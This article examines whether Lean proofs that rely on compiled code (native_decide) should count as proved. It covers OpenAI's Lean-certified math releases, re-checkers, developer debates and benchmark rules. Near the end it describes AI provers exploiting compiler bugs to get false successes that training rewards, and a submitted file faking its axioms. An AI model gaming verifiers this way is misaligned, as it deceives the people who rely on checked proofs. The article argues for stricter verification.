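On 1 August 2026, OpenAI released ten results on open problems, each with a Lean proof. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the main files contain no `sorry`, axiom declaration or `native_decide`, and the accompanying data lists only the three standard axioms. The data also gives the exact Lean names of the twelve main theorems, and the repository includes challenge files for Comparator. The review status is "agent-reviewed".

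Comparator runs Lean's own kernel and uses a second kernel, nanoda, only if someone enables it, so the article is wrong to call Comparator an independent kernel. The challenge files therefore don't show that a second kernel checked the proofs, or even that OpenAI ran Comparator, but they make it easier for outsiders to run it.

OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (6 October 2026) announced the next release, a much larger set of results from an internal model, some with Lean proofs. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) counts 722 manuscripts in 372 groups. About 42% of the main results had a formal version, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026). The repository's introduction, quoted in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), says that the manuscripts are at different stages of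 verification and that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the announcement because of a sign error in a proof.

It is unclear which axioms the October proofs use and which re-checkers OpenAI ran on them. The August release used only the standard axioms, but the hundreds of later manuscripts may use others. Because the Lean files are public, anyone with enough computing time can check the axioms. They would have to write a challenge file for each theorem and run Comparator with only the standard axioms permitted and nanoda enabled.

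They would also have to compare the Lean theorem with the manuscript. On the day of the October release, a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a study of OpenAI's earlier proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that the Lean proof didn't match the paper's proof, although Hansen thought the Lean version did solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models might have found two different proofs. In that case, re-checking the Lean proof would support the theorem but leave the written argument unverified.

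## Should results computed by compiled code count as proved?

Re-checkers can't confirm the result of a compiled program, and Mathlib and several benchmarks reject `native_decide` proofs. Lean's manual treats tactics such as `bv_decide` more leniently, and some users hope that Lean will eventually trust native evaluation in general.

### Why Lean's creator regretted the feature

Cheval asked in *Type theory of lean 4* (February 2022) whether Carneiro's consistency proof for Lean 3 also applied to Lean 4. Carneiro answered that `Lean.reduceBool`, the function the kernel then used to run compiled code, made this difficult. One would have to assume that every compiled result agrees with the logic.

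De Moura then wrote that he deeply regretted adding the function. He had meant it for people who accept a large trusted base with many bugs, as many do when they verify software with complex automatic solvers. He had never meant it for formalised mathematics, and the user he built it for never used it.

De Moura's main objection was that Lean's compiler was new and complicated, with many bugs that could be used to prove `False`. The kernel also relies on an outside library for large-number arithmetic, but he considered that a much smaller risk. People have tested the library heavily, its task is clearly specified, and other packages can replace it, whereas Lean had only one compiler.

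Carneiro replied that most people don't worry about compiler bugs, and that without overrides, a single audit of the compiler could at least cover every program it compiles. De Moura asked who would do that work, since the audit would have to include the runtime's low-level C code. The 2026 false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem supports de Moura's concern, because it relied on a bug in that code.

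De Moura also wanted to keep the ability to check Lean proofs with external programs, which would have needed their own fast way of running Lean code. The redesign in Lean 4.29 largely resolves this objection, because external checkers can now check everything in the proof except the compiled result.

Finally, he worried that Lean's reputation would suffer if a Lean proof of a major result turned out to depend on a compiler bug. Kevin Buzzard pointed out that mathematicians already accept much weaker evidence. His example was the theorem that every odd number greater than 5 is a sum of three primes. Hundreds of pages of mathematics prove it for large numbers, and custom code checks the smaller ones. Buzzard said that perhaps nobody but its author had ever read that code. Ulrik Buchholtz thought native evaluation in Lean would be far more trustworthy than such a program.

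Buchholtz's comparison is fair for an honest author, but it doesn't remove de Moura's worry, because readers expect more from a theorem described as "proved in Lean" than from the output of a C program. Carneiro's answer was to be open about different degrees of trust. He thought native evaluation was unsuitable when readers want to be convinced by looking at an axiom list, but reasonable for a result like the four-colour theorem, whose proof needs a large computation anyway.

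A user called Mac also defended the feature for quick proofs about small programs, including programs that call foreign code. Lean's logic may contain almost no description of such code, so running it can be the only practical way to establish what it returns. De Moura agreed that native evaluation was fine for experiments, and for software verification in projects without adversarial members, but he wanted Mathlib to ban it. Carneiro would have considered an exception for a clearly marked folder.

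### Could Lean make it trustworthy?

Mirek Olšák argued in December 2025, in the discussion that GasStationManager started, that native evaluation should eventually become trusted. His main reason was speed, since the kernel can't compete with compiled code in the long run. He considered three objections and thought that each had an answer:

- The compiler is large and somewhat buggy. Olšák thought that proving it correct would be a long project but not an unrealistic one.
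- Users can add their own replacement code. `native_decide` could report which unsafe functions it used, or run only code from a trusted part of the compiler.
- Native evaluation can have odd consequences without being contradictory, such as a natural number larger than any that one could reach by counting. Olšák suggested that people could simply imagine it as 10^100, or any number too large for a real computation to reach.

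Henrik Böving replied that Lean's developers don't want to verify the existing compiler, because they would have to repair the proofs whenever they changed it. He considered a separate, trusted engine for native computation more realistic. De Moura had suggested something similar in 2022: a much simpler compiler, used only for such proofs, that would be feasible to verify. Olšák had no objection to a separate compiler.

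Weiyi Wang's question about how to prevent conflicts like the one with the cardinality model is harder to answer. Olšák was willing to give up that interpretation of Lean's logic, but this resolves only that conflict. He also acknowledged that he knew of no specification that states `native_decide`'s assumptions as axioms. Without one, it isn't clear what a proof of the compiler's correctness would have to show.

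Jason Rute had proposed a more modest first step in May 2025, in Voss's discussion. He thought a version of `native_decide` without known exploits would deserve much more trust, because a false result would then mean that the compiler had a real bug, not just that someone had written a wrong override.

Tomas Skrivan later suggested forbidding `implemented_by` in native evaluation, except for a few selected functions that make numbers and arrays fast. This would leave other known exploits, including one Carneiro described that involves input and output. Lean's logic represents the state of the outside world as a value that a program passes along, so a program can save an old value and reuse it. In the logic, this returns the world to its earlier state, but the running program can't undo what has happened. Removing the known exploits would also require changing how Lean models input and output.

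The redesign in Lean 4.29 did not create the version Rute wanted, since authors can still add their own overrides.

### What projects and benchmarks accept

Mathlib doesn't allow `native_decide` because, according to the documentation in Mathlib's *Linter against deprecated syntax*, the tactic relies on the whole compiler being correct, and the compiler is so large and complicated that one can probably use the tactic to prove `False`. When Rothgang proposed an automatic warning in May 2025, Mathlib's regular checks didn't enforce the rule. Kyle Miller supported the warning because it can quickly show a contributor what is wrong, while Eric Wieser preferred a check of the axioms across the whole library. Mathlib now has the warning, which can miss some ways of writing the tactic, and also checks the library's axioms in a daily run of nanoda.

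The Lean Language Reference accepts native evaluation in fixed uses such as `bv_decide` but warns that general use can produce invalid proofs. These uses are fixed only within a particular release, because the developers keep adding replacements to the core library, including recent ones for checks over millions of numbers. The manual advises against native evaluation for anyone who needs an external checker to confirm the whole proof.

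Google DeepMind's benchmark *Formal Conjectures* (2026) contains 7,559 statements, of which 1,642 are open research conjectures. It accepts a solution only if the proof uses no axioms beyond the standard three, and it explicitly excludes `native_decide`. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, has the same rule and excludes the tactic because `implemented_by` can subvert it. Both papers identify the tactic by its old axiom, `Lean.ofReduceBool`, but their allowlists also exclude the new axioms.

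Thomas Bloom, the second author of *FrontierMath Erdős*, also runs the Erdős problems website, which collects questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Tao warned about extra axioms in a post recommending the site's guidance on AI-generated proofs. His warning covers `native_decide`, though he didn't name the tactic, and an author may not realise that the warning applies. Boris Alexeev, who used Harmonic's prover Aristotle to prove a formal version of one Erdős problem, wrote in the discussion Rute started that he had unknowingly posted proofs that used `native_decide`.

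PutnamBench is less explicit. Its page, *PutnamBench*, describes formal proofs as automatically checked by the compiler, a standard that a `native_decide` proof would meet. But the leaderboard has used SafeVerify, which rejects such proofs, for some submissions. The benchmark *lean eval* accepts or rejects `native_decide` proofs based entirely on Comparator and its list of permitted axioms.

A person can also review each use by hand. Kim Morrison did this for the proofs that Harmonic announced after the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Niels Voss's summary in Rute's discussion, Morrison concluded that the uses of `native_decide` were fine but a bit scary, because running them produced panics. A panic is a runtime error, such as reading past the end of an array, after which Lean can continue with a default value. The logical definition may give the same default, so a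 panic doesn't necessarily make the result wrong. Manual review is possible for a few competition problems, but not for thousands of proofs in a training run.

### How Rocq and Isabelle handle compiled results

The same choice arose earlier in other proof assistants, including Rocq, which has two fast ways to calculate. `vm_compute` translates a term into instructions for a virtual machine, and `native_compute` translates it into OCaml and then into machine code. Rocq's kernel itself uses these evaluators when it compares terms. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem relied on the virtual machine to check its many cases.

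Isabelle's `eval` method works outside the kernel. It generates a program from equations proved in Isabelle, runs it, and introduces the result through an oracle, a mechanism for accepting a theorem without deriving it from the rules of inference. Isabelle records that the theorem depends on an oracle.

| System | What runs the program | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Lean up to 4.28 | the kernel | the same axioms for every native evaluation |
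| Lean since 4.29 | the tactic | a separate axiom for each computation |
| Rocq's `vm_compute` and `native_compute` | the kernel | no entry in the output of `Print Assumptions` |
| Isabelle's `eval` | a method outside the kernel | an oracle in the output of `thm_oracles` |

Proofs that use Rocq's evaluators are convenient because readers see no additional assumption. But a bug in an evaluator is then a bug in the kernel, and the list of assumptions doesn't reveal it. The public list of critical bugs kept by Rocq's developers includes several evaluator bugs. In one, the virtual machine could confuse different values of a type with more than 256 constructors (the basic ways to build a value). In another, `native_compute` could give two Rocq names the same OCaml name and so confuse `True` with `False`. The developers fixed both.

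Rocq still avoids one of Lean's problems, because its users can't attach their own replacement code to an ordinary definition. Isabelle's users can, by telling the code generator to translate a constant into code they supply. Isabelle's `eval` therefore has roughly the same weakness as Lean's `native_decide`, and the current Lean design reports it much as Isabelle does.

Copying Rocq's approach in Lean would be difficult. In *Proofs by computation*, a discussion started by Mitra (2025), Chris Bailey explained that reduction in Lean depends on working out types and comparing terms along the way. He had tried adapting an abstract machine for fast evaluation to Lean's kernel, but it had to convert its results back into ordinary terms so often that it gained nothing. He also thought Rocq's `vm_compute` probably enlarges the trusted base about as much as `native_decide` does.

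### Alternatives to native evaluation

Sometimes a little more mathematics makes the computation unnecessary. In the 1990 Putnam problem that a model solved by checking about a million pairs of subsets, one has to count pairs S and T in {1, ..., 10} such that every element of S is greater than the size of T, and every element of T is greater than the size of S. If S has i elements and T has j, then S can use only the 10 - j numbers above j, and T only the 10 - i numbers above i. The number of pairs is therefore

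$$\sum_{i+j\le 10}\binom{10-j}{i}\binom{10-i}{j}=17{,}711.$$

This sum has 66 terms, which the kernel can calculate easily. The extra work is to prove in Lean that the formula counts the right pairs.

Another option is a tactic that builds a proof as it calculates. Mitra gives a function that finds the first digit of a number:

```lean
def fstdig (n : Nat) : Nat :=
  if n < 10 then n else fstdig (n / 10)
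```

`decide` failed to prove that `fstdig 7654321 = 7` because the function uses well-founded recursion, so Mitra wrote rules that let the simplification tactic `simp` do the calculation in steps. `simp` replaces `fstdig 7654321` with `fstdig 765432`, then with `fstdig 76543`, and so on down to 7, and the kernel checks the resulting proof. Mitra reports, without giving timings, that this is faster than `decide` but slower than `native_decide`. Each function also needs its own rules.

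Mitra wanted a general tactic of this kind that would take only a constant factor longer than `native_decide`. Adrian Marti asked whether something like `native_decide` could produce a proof for the kernel to check, and Böving replied that ordinary tactics such as `simp` and `grind` do this. Existing tactics work well for particular kinds of calculation, such as `norm_num` for arithmetic. But the proof usually grows with the number of steps, so a computation with billions of steps would produce a huge proof for the kernel to check.

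A SAT solver's certificate can be much shorter than the search that produced it. `bv_decide` checks the certificate with compiled code, but in principle one can translate it into a proof for the kernel instead. Böving considered the translation trivial, but certificates can be hundreds of megabytes or even gigabytes, and he expected the kernel to struggle with them in any form. Translation is therefore attractive for small certificates but can't replace `bv_decide` for the largest problems.

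The developers can also speed up the kernel's own calculations. The Lean Language Reference records a change that helps with functions like `fstdig`. When a natural number measures the progress of a well-founded recursion, Lean can reduce the function by counting down from that number, without working through the termination proof. For 7654321, the count starts high, but the calculation needs only seven calls.

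Carneiro thinks the kernel could still be made much faster, because its algorithm is hardly optimised. But changing it is risky. He wrote in Voss's discussion in May 2025 that steadily adding built-in operations had already introduced two soundness bugs. Rute suggested proving any improvement correct in Lean4Lean, the kernel written in Lean, before adopting it. This would make Lean faster without simply asking users to trust more code.

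A verified compiler would cover the most cases. It would also be the most expensive option, and Voss guessed that verifying Lean's compiler might require tens of millions of dollars of labour. Carneiro wrote that fully trusting a running program requires a system like CakeML or CompCert, two compilers with machine-checked proofs of correctness, and that Lean would not have one. Checking a particular compiled function against its definition would require the function's original form, which Lean doesn't store.

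The easiest way to gain confidence in a native result is to check the claim in its axiom with an independent program. For the Putnam problem, a few lines of Python can try all the pairs. If the program also gets 17,711, a bug in Lean's compiler is an unlikely explanation for the answer, because the two programs share very little code. But someone still has to check that the Python program tests the same condition as the Lean statement, and both could contain the same misunderstanding. Agreement is good evidence for the axiom but not a proof, so it wouldn't help the result pass a strict audit.

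### Who chooses the program

Suppose an engineer uses `bv_decide` to show that optimised cryptographic code gives the same result as a simple version. The tactic runs the same program that other people have used on many problems, and the engineer has nothing to gain from a false result. The proof would be wrong only if a compiler or runtime bug changed the answer for this particular formula from `false` to `true`. The engineer can reasonably call the result proved, as long as they mention that it relies on trusting the compiler.

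Users of Lean's new verified kernel accept a similar risk, because they too trust the compiler to handle one fixed program correctly.

A model that may use `native_decide` freely chooses which programs to run, and training rewards it when they return `true`. If one program in a million wrongly returns `true`, an author who runs a single program has a one-in-a-million chance of being misled, but a model that tries ten million will get about ten false successes on average, which training then reinforces. The failure rate for ordinary users is therefore weak evidence of how safe `native_decide` is in training.

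In the discussion that Rute started, Timothy Chow distinguished two kinds of adversary, a government with almost unlimited resources and an AI model that isn't malicious but is good at finding and exploiting subtle bugs. He recommended stating which adversary a check is meant to stop.

Knowing the author isn't enough either. As Alexeev's experience shows, an honest mathematician may publish a program that a model wrote. Limiting a model to `bv_decide` is safer than allowing `native_decide`, because the model then controls only the problem, not the checking program. The auditor still has to rerun the checking program, since a submitted file can fake its axioms.

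For training and most benchmarks, rejecting `native_decide` seems the better policy. Models mostly use it for small calculations, and GasStationManager's limited tests suggest that ordinary proofs can replace these. The rule could be a bigger obstacle for research problems that need a large computation. *FrontierMath Erdős* includes one, the question of how many colours are needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is known to be 5, 6 or 7, and the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each value. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey ruled out 4 by using a computer to show that a finite set of points can't be coloured this way with four colours.

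A model could rule out 5 in the same way and so disprove one of the benchmark's conjectures. But if the kernel couldn't process the certificate, the model would have to use native evaluation, and the problem would count as unsolved under Adamczewski and Bloom's rules. Mathematicians could still publish the set of points and the certificate, and check them with independent programs.
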